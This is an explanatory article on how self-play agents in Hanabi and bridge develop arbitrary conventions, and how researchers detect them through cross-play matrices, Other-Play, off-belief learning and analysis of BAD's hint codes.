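# Conventions in self-play Hanabi and bridge agents, and how to read them from their policies

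## Hanabi, self-play and what a hint literally says

Hanabi is a cooperative card game by Antoine Bauza for two to five players, who can see one another's cards but not their own. They score as a team by playing cards in the right order, and can communicate about the cards only through a limited supply of hints. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed the game as a test for artificial intelligence in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) and released free software for it. Many researchers now use Hanabi to study how programs learn to cooperate.

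Many of these programs, or agents, learn by playing with copies of themselves. As they become very good at the game, some of their moves turn into signals. A red hint may come to mean "play your second card", although nothing in the rules connects the two. These meanings, which partners share but the rules do not supply, are called conventions. Agents that learn to bid in the card game bridge develop them too. Nobody writes the conventions down during training, so researchers have to infer them from the agent's play, where it is easy to find patterns that the agent's success does not depend on. Researchers therefore need to know how much a partner can learn from a move without any convention, and in Hanabi the rules determine that exactly.

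### The two-player game

The deck has 50 cards in five colours, usually red, green, blue, yellow and white. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Two players take five cards each and hold them facing outwards. Together they try to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, so a perfect game uses 25 cards. The other 25 are spare copies. The 5s have no spares, so a team that discards one can no longer finish that colour.

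Each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint uses up one of the team's eight hint tokens. It names one colour or one rank, and Bauza's English rules for *Hanabi* require the player to point to all of the partner's cards that match. In the version that researchers use, a hint must match at least one card, so a player can't use one to say that the partner has no red cards. Discarding a card puts it face up on the table and regains a token, but nobody may discard while the team has all eight tokens.

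A played card succeeds if it is the next card its colour's stack needs. Otherwise it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. Completing a stack with a 5 also returns a token. After a discard or a play, the player draws a new card without looking at it. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has had one more turn after someone draws the last card. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25.

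Studies differ on how to score a game in which the team loses its third life. Under the publisher's French rules (Cocktail Games, 2016), the game ends at once and the team loses. Bard and colleagues accordingly give such a game zero points, while much of the earlier research let the team keep the points it had scored. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calls these strict and partial scoring. The choice can reverse a ranking. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) compared its learning agent, BAD, with two hand-written programs, FireFlower and SmartBot. FireFlower scores higher than SmartBot under partial scoring (23.37 to 23.09) but lower under strict scoring (22.56 to 22.99). BAD's score drops from 24.174 under partial scoring to 23.917 under strict scoring, with no change in how it plays.

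### A red hint, read literally

On the first turn of a game, Alice holds the red 1, red 4, blue 2, green 3 and white 5. Bob can see these cards but knows nothing about his own. Alice uses a token to hint red, pointing only at Bob's second card.

Bob now knows that his second card is red and that his other four are not, since Alice would have had to point at every red card. Human players can easily forget the negative information, but the software of Bard and colleagues by default records both kinds for the agent, so that the game does not become a memory test. Bob sees two of the ten red cards in Alice's hand, so his own must be one of the other eight: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, a 4 and the 5.

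Read literally, Alice's hint makes the card she pointed at, Bob's second, the worst one in his hand to play. No stack has been started, so only a 1 will fit. Before the hint, 14 of the 45 cards Bob could not see were 1s, so his second card had a 31% chance of success. Now he knows it is one of eight possible red cards, two of which are 1s, so its chance is 25%. Each card Alice did not touch is one of 37 unseen cards that are not red, and 12 of those are 1s, which gives it a 32% chance.

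Most people in Bob's seat would still play the card. They would ask why Alice used a token to hint at it, and conclude that she wants it played. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners, in their first game, confidently play cards that a hint has only partly identified. Their confidence comes from their partner's choice of that hint over others, and the rules don't guarantee what that choice means.

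The rules do guarantee a hint's literal information, which many papers call grounded information. Fukushima and colleagues build it from the hints that touched a card, the hints that did not touch it while it was in the hand, and the copies visible in the partner's hand, the discard pile and the stacks. A hint about one card can also help identify the card next to it. For example, if Bob can prove that his first card is the last unseen blue 3, his second card cannot be a blue 3. Calculating the exact risk of a play therefore requires considering the whole hand at once. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, assign this calculation to an imaginary "literal observer", who knows everything that follows from the rules and never asks why the partner did anything. Under a test from Foerster and colleagues, information is literal if it would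 be just as useful had the partner picked the hint at random.

### Why literal hints run short

A hint gives a colour or a rank, never both. Unless counting or exclusion helps, a player needs two hints to know a card fully, and the team doesn't get enough hints to do this for all 25 cards it needs to play. Bard and colleagues calculate the maximum number of hints in a game. The team starts with eight tokens and can get four more by completing stacks (the fifth stack ends the game, so its token comes too late). The rest must come from discards. Of the 25 spare cards, at least eight are still in the players' hands when the deck runs out, so at most 17 discards can earn a usable token. The team therefore has at most 29 hints for 25 cards with two properties each.

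This does not prove that literal play must fail, because one hint can touch several cards, and a card can be safe to play before it is fully known. At the start of the game, for example, any 1 is safe whatever its colour. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) trained agents to treat every past move as if the partner had chosen it at random, so that they could use only its literal content. The agents still learned to give helpful hints, because they could expect the partner to act sensibly on the facts. They averaged 20.92 points when playing with copies of themselves. In more than 60% of their plays, they knew both the colour and the rank of the card. In about another 28%, they knew only the rank, and the researchers found that the cards in these plays were safe in any colour.

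So good literal play scores about 21 points, though the true ceiling may be slightly higher because a trained network only approximates the best literal strategy. For players who cheat by looking at their own cards, the best average Foerster and colleagues knew of is 24.9. BAD averages 23.917 without looking, under the same strict scoring, which recovers about three of the four points between literal play and open hands. It does this by conveying more information with each move. Foerster and colleagues found that an observer who uses hints and counting, and also knows how the agent chooses its moves, has about 40% less uncertainty about a hand than one who uses hints and counting alone.

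### Beliefs and policies

A player's belief is a probability distribution over the hands that the player might be holding. At the start of a two-player game there are about 6.2 × 10^13 ways to fill the two hands, so nobody writes such a belief out in full, but the way it should change after a partner's move is simple. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from Bayes' rule, which in a shortened form reads

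P(hand | action) ∝ P(action | hand) × P(hand).

The last term is Bob's belief before the move. The middle term is the chance that his partner would have made this move if Bob held a given hand. Bob multiplies the two for every possible hand, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

On literal information, Bob's second card has a 25% chance of being a red 1. Bob also knows from experience that Alice gives this hint 60% of the time when the card is a red 1 and 5% of the time when it is not (these two figures are invented). The two products are 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 and 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375, so the chance that the card is a red 1 rises to 0.15 / 0.1875, or 80%. If Alice were equally likely to give the hint in either case, the chance would stay at 25%. The increase depends entirely on what Bob knows about Alice's habits, so if he is wrong about them, he will be confident in a wrong estimate.

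Those habits are her policy. A policy is a rule that takes everything an agent has seen and done so far, in order, and returns its next action, or a probability for each possible action. The standard name for that record is the action-observation history, which is the term used in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026). Two players can follow the same policy and still act differently, because they see different cards. In most of the learning agents discussed so far, the policy is a neural network with some form of memory. It usually contains no explicit table of beliefs, though BAD does compute one. The other agents rely on whatever summary of the past their networks have learned to keep.

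### Learning from one's own copies

In self-play, a single learning process controls both seats. In one common method, a network takes the history of the game as input and estimates, for each legal move, how many more points the team will score if the agent makes that move. These estimates are worthless at first. The agent usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but occasionally makes a random one to find out what happens. The training program then compares the estimates with the points the team went on to score, adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference, and starts another game. Both players normally use the same network, so what it learns in one seat is immediately available in the other.

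This takes an enormous number of games. Bellemare's *A Cooperative Benchmark* describes an agent that made 20 billion moves in training, over roughly 300 million games, and ended up averaging 22.73 points in the two-player game. He estimates that people would need 166 million hours to play as much.

If Alice sometimes hints at random to explore during training, Bob can conclude less from any of her hints, because she might have given the same hint whatever cards he held. Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) addresses this by also showing Bob the move Alice would have made if she weren't exploring. After training, Alice stops exploring, so Bob needs only the move he sees. SAD agents averaged 23.87 points in the two-player game.

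A red hint can come to mean "play your second card" through an accident of training. Suppose that at some stage the network, in Bob's seat, happens to play the second card slightly more often after a red hint than after other hints. In Alice's seat, it then scores slightly higher by hinting red when Bob's second card fits and avoiding red when it does not, and its estimates shift accordingly. A red hint is now real evidence that the second card fits, so playing that card becomes a better move for Bob, which makes the hint more useful to Alice. Hu and colleagues describe self-play conventions in these terms, as the result of each agent adapting to its partner's random biases. If the early accident had favoured blue hints or the fifth card, the same process could have produced a different convention.

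The shared reward doesn't prevent this. Both players get the same points, so both gain from any code that works, and neither gains by misleading the other. In self-play they never meet an unfamiliar partner, so using a code that such a partner couldn't follow doesn't lower their score.

Hu and colleagues show the same thing in a simple game that Hayler and colleagues call Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, or lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also give up and receive a point or less. The lamp has no meaning of its own, so the pair can score 10 points every time whether they use "on" to mean dog or cat. Removing the barrier works without any agreement but leaves only 5 points. Hu and colleagues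 trained ten agents separately by self-play, and all of them learned to use the lamp. About half settled on one code and half on the other.

Those ten runs differed by chance, which researchers control with a seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator and so fixes the network's initial weights, the deals and the trial moves. Different seeds give independent training runs of the same method. Hu and Foerster trained 13 SAD agents for each number of players, and Hu and colleagues trained five of each kind of agent in Hanabi. A seed can also fix the shuffle of a single deck. Fukushima and Puphal have five "seed models" (trained networks) at each level of training and play 1,000 games with different "environment seeds" (shuffled decks). Testing one network on a thousand decks can establish that it plays its second card after a red hint, but researchers need more training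 runs to learn whether the method tends to produce that habit or this network developed it by chance.

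## What makes a regularity a convention, and what swapping partners shows

A habit that appears in one training run but not the next may be a convention or just a quirk that nothing else depends on. Most attempts to define a convention start from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) is about people. For example, Americans drive on the right, but they would do just as well on the left if everyone did.

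### Lewis's definition

Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which people can fit their actions together in several ways and all gain from doing so. Two friends want to meet for dinner, for example, and don't care which of two restaurants they go to as long as they pick the same one. A convention is an arbitrary solution to a problem of this kind that keeps coming up. It sustains itself, because nobody has a reason to depart from it alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his full definition. In slightly simpler words, a regularity is a convention in a group if, whenever the situation arises:

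1. everyone follows the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone follow it, as long as at least all but one of them do;
5. everyone would prefer that everyone follow some other, incompatible regularity, as long as at least all but one of them followed that.

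These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

Suppose two copies of a Hanabi agent, Alice and Bob, treat a red hint as a request to play the second card. They meet the third condition exactly, because they share one score. They meet the first if they nearly always follow the rule. A researcher can test the fourth by changing only one copy. If Alice starts to hint red at random while Bob still responds by playing his second card, their score should fall. The fifth is easy to show here because Hanabi's colours are interchangeable. If both copies swap the roles of red and blue, their new code will be incompatible with the original but earn the same average score.

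The second condition and common knowledge concern what people think, and they do not apply well to a neural network. The network's estimate of the points that follow a red hint is accurate only if the partner plays the second card, so in a weak sense the estimate includes an expectation about the partner. However, training does not require the network to represent what the partner knows about the network's own knowledge.

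Philosophers had already questioned these conditions for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tyler Burge's example of an isolated society whose members believe, as their religion teaches, that their language is the only possible one. Burge thinks their language still rests on convention. He considers it arbitrary because it arose by historical accident and its speakers could have learned, with similar effort, a different language that served them about as well. For trained agents, researchers can investigate this by rerunning the training with a new seed, which takes about the same amount of computing, and seeing whether a different code emerges.

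Researchers can apply Lewis's account to Hanabi agents if they drop its conditions about knowledge. A convention is then a regularity, shared by partners, that gives an action a meaning beyond what the rules guarantee, where another regularity could have served the same purpose. Requiring a meaning excludes conventions such as driving on the right, which Lewis's account covers.

Regularities differ in how easily another could have done the same job. Cailin O'Connor measures how arbitrary a solution is by how likely it was to emerge, and concludes that almost everything is at least a little conventional. By this measure, a code that half of training runs adopt is more arbitrary than one that nearly all adopt, even if both work equally well.

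Bard and colleagues use "convention" more loosely, for the parts of a policy that interrelate, and define it technically as a set of constraints on the policy. If Alice hints red only when Bob's second card is playable, and Bob plays that card whenever she hints red, each player's behavior depends on the other's. The definition also covers what Bob can infer from a hint Alice doesn't give. If she could have hinted red and chose not to, he has some evidence that his second card isn't playable. But the definition doesn't require that an alternative arrangement exist. When Alice points out Bob's 1s on the first turn and he plays one, their actions interrelate just as closely, though Bob needs only the rules to know that the card is safe.

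They add that talk of a trained agent's conventions is "merely a convenient abstraction", because the agent learns a policy without explicitly encoding them. "Red means play your second card" is an observer's summary of many separate actions. That summary may hold early in the game and fail later, or hold only when the second card is also the newest. Evidence for a convention therefore has to come from what the policy does across many situations.

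### Hints, skill and habits

A hint's literal meaning is the same with every partner, so it is not a convention. Skilled players also share many regularities that need no convention. For example, they keep a card they know is a 5, because the deck has no second copy of it. This helps the team whether or not the partners have met before, and no alternative regularity, such as discarding 5s, would serve the same purpose. Two unskilled agents may score badly together because they lack such habits, even when neither misunderstands the other.

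An agent can also exploit a habit that its partner would have anyway. For example, a hand-written program might always play its newest card after a hint. An agent that trains with this program will learn to hint only when that card is playable. This best response to the program's habit can look exactly like a convention, but the program would keep playing its newest card even if the hints were random. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of Lewis's account that requires mutual dependence, in which each person's belief that the others conform is a reason to conform.

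Self-play can turn a habit into a convention. When a red hint gets its meaning by accident, Alice's hints at first only exploit a habit Bob happens to have. The hints and the habit then reinforce each other, until each is useful because of the other.

Some inferences about a partner's purpose are harder to classify, such as a beginner's guess that a partner wants a hinted card played. This guess has an alternative, since two partners could read the same hint as a warning not to discard the card. But a stranger would guess "play it" much more easily than "play the card two places to its left". On O'Connor's view, both rules are conventional, but the second is far more so.

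### The lever game

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) use a simple game to show why some of these choices are harder for strangers than others. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. They get 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers have no labels that both players can see, so strangers can only choose at random, and they match one time in ten, for an expected score of 0.1.

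If one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1, partners who have practised together should ignore it, since any of the other nine pays more. Strangers should both pull it, because they can both identify it as the odd one and collect 0.9. If they chose at random among the other nine, they would match one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. Strangers should therefore choose the odd lever even if it paid only 0.12.

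Hu and colleagues ran this game with 30 seeds. The self-play agents earned 1 point with their training partners and failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Agents trained with Other-Play, whose partners see the game under a random relabelling, earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner. The relabelling shuffles only the nine equal levers, so an agent that pulls one of them matches its partner one time in nine.

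Pulling any one of the nine full-paying levers could become a convention, and only chance or history favours one over another. Choosing among them breaks a symmetry of the game, which is a relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. An agent breaks a symmetry when it treats options differently even though the relabelling would exchange them. Both players pulling the 0.9 lever also meets Lewis's conditions, since each wants to pull it if the other does and other levers would have worked. But it breaks no symmetry, so strangers can find it by reasoning from the payoffs.

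Whether a choice breaks a symmetry depends on what the players are assumed to share. Ten levers in a row on a wall are not interchangeable to two people who can both see which is leftmost. Thomas Schelling called options that stand out, like the leftmost lever, focal points, and people use them to coordinate without talking. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude focal points by assuming that strangers share a description of the game but no labels.

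The lever problem doesn't arise for self-play in chess or Go. As MacQueen and Wright (2023) explain in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that is in equilibrium (neither player can gain by changing strategy alone) guarantees its player a certain result against any opponent. Equilibrium strategies in coordination games have no such guarantee. MacQueen and Wright measure the danger by a strategy's vulnerability, which is its score with its training partners minus its score with the worst new partners in a chosen set. A self-play agent in the lever game scores 1 with its old partner and 0 with one that learned to pull another lever, so its vulnerability is 1.

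### The cat-or-dog game

In the lever game, players only have to coordinate on a choice. In the cat-or-dog game, Alice also has a fact to communicate to Bob. She can signal it with the lamp, which loses no points, or reveal it by removing the barrier, which loses 5. The pair gets 1 point if she gives up instead, and half a point if Bob gives up.

Agents from different self-play runs scored either +10 or −10 when they used the lamp together, depending on whether they had learned the same code. Hu and colleagues trained agents with off-belief learning, in which first-level agents interpret past actions only literally. These agents removed the barrier instead, which deducted 5 points. They scored 10 − 5 = 5 points, half of what a shared code would earn, whether they played with themselves or with agents from any other run.

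Removing the barrier is literal communication, so Alice doesn't need to know her partner's code, but she does need some confidence in his competence. The same researchers tried a method that prepares agents for a partner who acts completely at random. Those agents gave up and took the 1 point, because giving up points to show Bob the animal is useless if he ignores what he sees.

The lamp code breaks a symmetry. Exchanging the words "cat" and "dog" everywhere in the rules would leave the game the same, but "on means dog" would become "on means cat". If the animals were relabelled at random for one player, as in Other-Play, a guess based on the lamp would be right half the time and earn 0 points on average, while removing the barrier would still earn 5.

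A small change to the payoffs, using invented figures, removes the symmetry between the codes but still lets partners learn incompatible ones. Suppose both animals are equally likely, a correct guess of "dog" scores 11 points, a correct guess of "cat" scores 10, and switching the lamp on loses 1. If "on" means dog, the pair scores 11 − 1 = 10 for a dog and 10 for a cat. If "on" means cat, it scores 11 for a dog and 10 − 1 = 9 for a cat, which also averages 10. The codes are equally good, but no relabelling can turn one into the other because the first always scores 10 and the second scores 11 or 9. If Alice uses one and Bob the other, they average −10.5. Other-Play would have no symmetry to shuffle here, so nothing in the method would stop separate runs from learning different codes.

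Arbitrary conventions of this second kind also occur in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues applied Other-Play to the game by permuting its five colours, which stops agents from giving different colours different meanings. One of the resulting agents still used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours doesn't affect this rule because it treats them all alike, but a partner can't know that the hint means the fifth card rather than the fourth. *Off-Belief Learning* notes that Other-Play prevents only the arbitrary conventions that break a symmetry.

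### The cross-play matrix

To test whether separate training runs have learned compatible policies, researchers pair the resulting agents and record the scores in a square table called the cross-play matrix. Each row is the agent in the first seat, and each column is the agent in the second. The diagonal cells, where an agent plays with a copy of itself, contain self-play scores, and the rest contain cross-play scores. Researchers usually report the average of each group and the gap between the two averages.

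Averaging cross-play scores can obscure which agents are compatible. Suppose that five of ten cat-or-dog agents learn one lamp code and five learn the other. All ten diagonal cells contain +10. Of the other 90 cells, the 40 that pair agents with the same code contain +10, and the 50 that pair agents with different codes contain −10. The average cross-play score is therefore about −1.1, although every pair scores either +10 or −10. If the agents are sorted by code, the full matrix shows the two groups as two blocks of high scores.

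The 2020 study of Other-Play built a matrix of twelve Hanabi agents for each of four training methods. The twelve came from three seeds for each of four network designs, and every pair played 10,000 games. The methods were SAD alone, SAD with Other-Play, SAD with an auxiliary task, and SAD with both. In the auxiliary task, the network also learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or unknown. The 2021 study of off-belief learning used five seeds of a single design for each method, so the two halves of the table below are not strictly comparable.

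| Agents in two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| **2020 study** | | |
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| **2021 study** | | |
| Other-Play with auxiliary task | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
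| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

These results made SAD the standard example of arbitrary conventions. Its agents lost nearly 90% of their score when they changed partners. The four methods of 2020 have self-play averages within 0.16 points of one another, but their cross-play averages range from 2.52 to 22.07. A high self-play score therefore doesn't indicate whether a new partner could follow the agent's play.

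The auxiliary task alone raised cross-play by 15 points without shuffling any colours. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the task encouraging agents to act on literal information and confident predictions. They also report each average without the worst agent in the matrix. Leaving that agent out raises the auxiliary-task group's cross-play average from 17.65 to 21.09. Most of the group therefore had compatible policies, but the excluded agent was incompatible with nearly all of the other eleven, averaging only about 0.45 points with them.

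The gap between self-play and cross-play scores measures how far conventions differ between runs, not how much the agents use them. In the OBL rows, level 1 and level 4 agents both have small gaps, but for different reasons. Level 1 agents lose only 0.07 points when they change partners, because they rely on literal information and have no private codes to misread. Level 4 agents lose only 0.34, even though they do give actions extra meanings. They score more than three points higher than level 1 agents in self-play, and they play more cards that they could not have identified from the facts alone. Separate runs arrive at nearly the same meanings because each level interprets actions through the level below, starting from the same literal reading.

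### Conventions as groups of compatible policies

In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) define a convention as a set of policies that score well with one another. A policy can belong to several sets if it can adapt to different partners, much as a bilingual person can speak French with one friend and English with another. For a population of trained agents, they look for these sets in the cross-play matrix. One of their two methods groups agents whose rows are similar, meaning that they do well with the same partners. This method should sort the ten imaginary cat-or-dog agents by their two lamp codes without any information about lamps.

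The groups are useful for training. Sriraman and colleagues build partners that can follow only some of a game's conventions, then train another agent to find out what each partner can do. In a repeated matching game, this agent typically spends three to six turns testing whether its partner will switch to a higher-scoring convention, while most rival methods adopt the partner's convention within one to three. When conventions differed in value, the agent scored 10–50% higher than the rivals with adaptable partners and 0–5% lower with inflexible ones. The three test games involved matching actions, meeting at landmarks and sharing out manufacturing work, and the researchers knew in advance what the conventions should be in each.

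Their definition captures mutual fit and allows for one convention being better than another, but it leaves out what any action means. The cat-or-dog agents that remove the barrier would also form a neat group, though they use no code. A weak agent's profile of low scores may look like an unfamiliar convention. The researcher also has to choose the number of groups, using statistics or knowledge of the task.

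A single label for the whole policy is too coarse for Hanabi. Two agents might share a convention for number hints but not for colour hints, and how well they score together would depend on how often that difference matters. Sriraman and colleagues name their reliance on scores as a main limitation and suggest adding records of what the agents do.

### Playing with people

The 2020 study also tested two agents with 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent that also had the auxiliary task, and one with a leading self-play agent from Hu and Foerster's earlier work, in random order. They were told nothing about either agent beforehand. Since some decks are much harder than others, the researchers gave each deck to two people, one playing with each agent.

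People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. These averages use partial scoring, which keeps the points earned before the third life is lost. Under strict scoring, which gives those games zero, only three of the 20 games with the self-play agent would have counted, so its average could not have exceeded 3.75.

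Unlike the SAD agents that did badly in the matrix, the self-play agent played well with agents that differed from it only in their seed. It averaged 20.99 with them, about a point below the Other-Play group's average of 22.07. With people, it scored 6.6 points less than the Other-Play agent. Agents that score similarly across seeds can therefore score very differently with human partners. The test supports the idea that people found the Other-Play agent easier to follow, but it involved only one agent of each kind, and a different seed might have changed the size of the difference.

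Hu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2021 with Clone Bot, a network they trained to imitate people's moves on an online games site. Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 when paired with agents from other training seeds, but only 8.55 with Clone Bot. OBL level 1 agents scored slightly lower across seeds, at 20.85, but reached 13.56 with Clone Bot.

### How far the scores can be trusted

When two agents score badly together in the cat-or-dog game, they must disagree about the lamp, because they have nothing else to disagree about. A Hanabi policy may contain dozens of codes for playing, saving and discarding cards, so SAD's score of 2.52 doesn't show which codes clashed, how many did, or on which turns. A team can lose all three lives by repeatedly misreading a single code. Under strict scoring, a pair that reaches 20 points and then makes its third mistake gets zero, the same as a pair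 that fails in its first few turns.

A poor result with an unfamiliar partner may not come directly from a misunderstanding. The partner can lead an agent into positions it rarely met in training, where it may choose badly even though it has read every hint correctly. Researchers can rule out general weakness by checking that both agents play well with their own copies, but they need the record of moves to tell a misread signal from poor play in a strange position.

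Agents from separate training runs can score well together because they all learned the same arbitrary convention. The Other-Play agents of 2021 averaged 21.77 with one another, and all the runs had come to use number hints to tell a partner to play a card. To build a partner that preferred colour hints, Hu and colleagues added a reward for them early in training. The Other-Play agents averaged 4.05 with this partner, called Color Bot. Their use of number hints was therefore a convention, and another was possible. Comparing the runs only with each other could not have revealed this, because they all shared the convention.

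The seeds might agree because they share a network design, training settings or code. Two laboratories that followed the same published description would differ in many of these details. In the 2020 study, Hanabi agents that combined SAD and Other-Play cooperated almost perfectly when they had the simplest networks, but their cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complicated.

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such details. They made 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in the type and size of the network, the initial weights, how the learning rate changed over time and several other settings, and trained eight seeds of each. Of the 176 agents, they kept those from the 11 versions that averaged at least 5 points in self-play. They then compared pairs of seeds from the same version with pairs from different versions.

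The averages were nearly identical, at 4.89 points within a version (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 across versions (4.75 to 4.94). To compute them, the researchers used each seed in only one pairing per version, so that a few weak agents could not distort many cells. In one version, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest.

Wolski and colleagues conclude that cross-play between seeds is a reasonable substitute for cross-play between separate implementations of Other-Play. They tested this in one game, Yokai, a recent alternative to Hanabi for research on unfamiliar partners. Every version that passed their self-play threshold used a network with memory, and all the versions used the same learning algorithm, PPO. One team wrote them all, so the comparison could not include how separate teams might interpret the same instructions differently. They leave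 open whether the result extends to off-belief learning or to Q-learning, the family of methods behind the OBL agents in Hanabi.

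## Which conventions trained Hanabi agents develop, and why

Researchers can't tell from cross-play scores what an agent's particular hints mean, so they also have to look at the games. They have found conventions for signaling that a partner should play a card, play several cards in a certain order, or keep a card instead of discarding it. Which conventions an agent learns depends partly on chance and partly on its training method, since each method makes some conventions easy to learn and others useless.

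### Colour hints that name a position

Some agents use a colour hint to indicate a position in the partner's hand. One example is BAD, a learning agent from 2018. Foerster and colleagues found that when one copy of BAD hints red or yellow, the other copy plays its newest card on its next turn in over 80% of cases. That card need not be red or yellow.

Suppose Bob holds, from oldest to newest, a red 4, a white 5, a blue 1, a green 3 and a white 3. The white stack has reached 2, so the white 3 is playable, but the green stack is empty. If Alice hints 3, she also points at the green 3, and if she hints white, she also points at the white 5. With BAD's code she can hint red instead, which points at Bob's oldest card but leads him to play his newest, the white 3. The literal content of the hint is only that his oldest card is red and the other four are not.

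According to Foerster and colleagues, the agents develop the code because it saves hints. A player usually knows least about the newest card, because the fewest hints have been given since it was drawn. Identifying that card through the literal meaning of hints may take two of them, while with the code, one hint is enough to get it played.

A code that used only red would often be unavailable, because a hint must match at least one card. A random five-card hand from a full deck has no red card 31% of the time, but no red or yellow card only 7% of the time. This may be why BAD uses two colours for the same message. All the highest-performing agents that Foerster and colleagues studied used two colours to mean "play your newest card". However, these agents may not all have found the code independently. Each training run had a population of 30 agents, and the training program occasionally replaced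 a weak agent's network with a slightly altered copy of a stronger one, so a successful code could spread.

The evidence for a second position code is weaker. After a white or blue hint, the partner discards its newest card more than 25% of the time. But BAD discards its newest card by default, so some of these discards would probably have followed any hint that didn't signal a play. The 80% figure is stronger evidence, because an agent that averages 24 points can't often play cards without information about them. It must be getting some information that the newest card is playable.

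Colours used in position codes also lose their ordinary use. If a red hint means "play your newest card", Alice can't simply hint red to get an older red card played, so the agents may need another convention for that card. David Wu, who wrote the rival program FireFlower, noticed that BAD seemed to have further conventions for older red and yellow cards.

### Order, danger and silence

Wu looked through only a small sample of BAD's games and the beliefs it had computed in them. Foerster and colleagues published his comments as anecdotal evidence, and in them he often says he could not work out a rule exactly.

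When a red or yellow hint from BAD touched several cards, it often signalled the partner to play more than one, usually from newest to oldest. When a hint touched the newest card and others, the order was more often oldest to newest. Wu was confident that some ordering convention applied in each case, because the computed beliefs clearly favoured one order, but he had too few cases to say when each convention applied. Either order would work if both partners used it.

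BAD also sometimes gave a hint about an older card to suggest that it would become playable after one more card of its color. If Bob's card is a green 3 and the green stack is at 1, he can hold the card until someone plays the green 2, then play it without another hint.

BAD's habit of discarding its newest card is a convention, since discarding the oldest would work as well if both partners expected it. A shared default lets Alice know which card Bob will discard next. If that card is a 5, or the last copy of a card the team still needs, she has to stop him. Wu thought a green hint that didn't touch the newest card meant that card was dangerous to discard, and all the examples he remembered involved 5s. Alice can also protect the card with a hint that touches it.

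According to Wu, BAD protects such cards so reliably that the partner can infer from almost any other move that the newest card is safe to lose. In an invented example, Bob's newest card has a 10% chance of being a 5. Alice fails to protect a 5 only one time in twenty, and she always makes some other move when the card is not a 5. If she makes another move, the chance that the card is a 5 falls to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.9), or about 0.6%. The inference no longer holds when both players know that Bob has a useless card, such as a spare copy of one already on the stacks. He will then discard the useless card, so Alice has no urgent reason to protect the newest one.

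Plays and discards can carry information too. Foerster and colleagues report that BAD sometimes plays a card that doesn't fit to inform its partner, which loses the team a life. Wu describes a game in which a discard implied that a card in the other player's hand was almost certainly red, because BAD would probably have done something else if the card were another color. This information had no immediate use, and such an inference matters to the team only if the partner acts on it. The discard may not have been a convention, since any consistent policy lets a partner who knows it infer something from each move.

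Wu also found a hint that seemed to be a mistake. Near the end of a game the team was about to win, BAD gave a hint that made its partner less certain of a card's true identity, and the partner then discarded a 4 that the team could still have used. Wu speculates that late mistakes like this persist through training because they lower the average score so little. The lost 4 would matter only if its other copy were the last card in the deck. A researcher who tried to explain the hint as a convention might therefore be reading meaning into a quirk.

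Most of BAD's hints made sense to Wu, and its conventions were mostly consistent from one turn to the next. Wu points out that an agent's conventions could in principle change completely with the turn number, repeating every three turns, which people would find extremely hard to follow.

### Keeping signals clear during training

Alice's random moves during training make it harder for Bob to learn a position code from her hints. Hu and Foerster work out how much this matters. If Alice makes a random move with probability ε, choosing evenly among n moves, then she gives a certain hint with these probabilities:

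- 1 − ε + ε/n when Bob's hand calls for it
- ε/n when it does not.

In a two-player game there are 20 possible moves: five plays, five discards and ten hints. With an exploration rate of ε = 0.1, and treating all 20 moves as legal, Bob's partner gives the hint with probability 0.905 when his hand calls for it and 0.005 when it doesn't. If half of all hands call for the hint, Bob can be over 99% sure that his does. If only one hand in a hundred calls for it, the products are 0.905 × 0.01 and 0.005 × 0.99, so he can be only about 65% sure. Exploration therefore does the most damage to signals for rare situations. In SAD's training, the highest exploration rate was 10%, and many of the parallel games used far lower rates.

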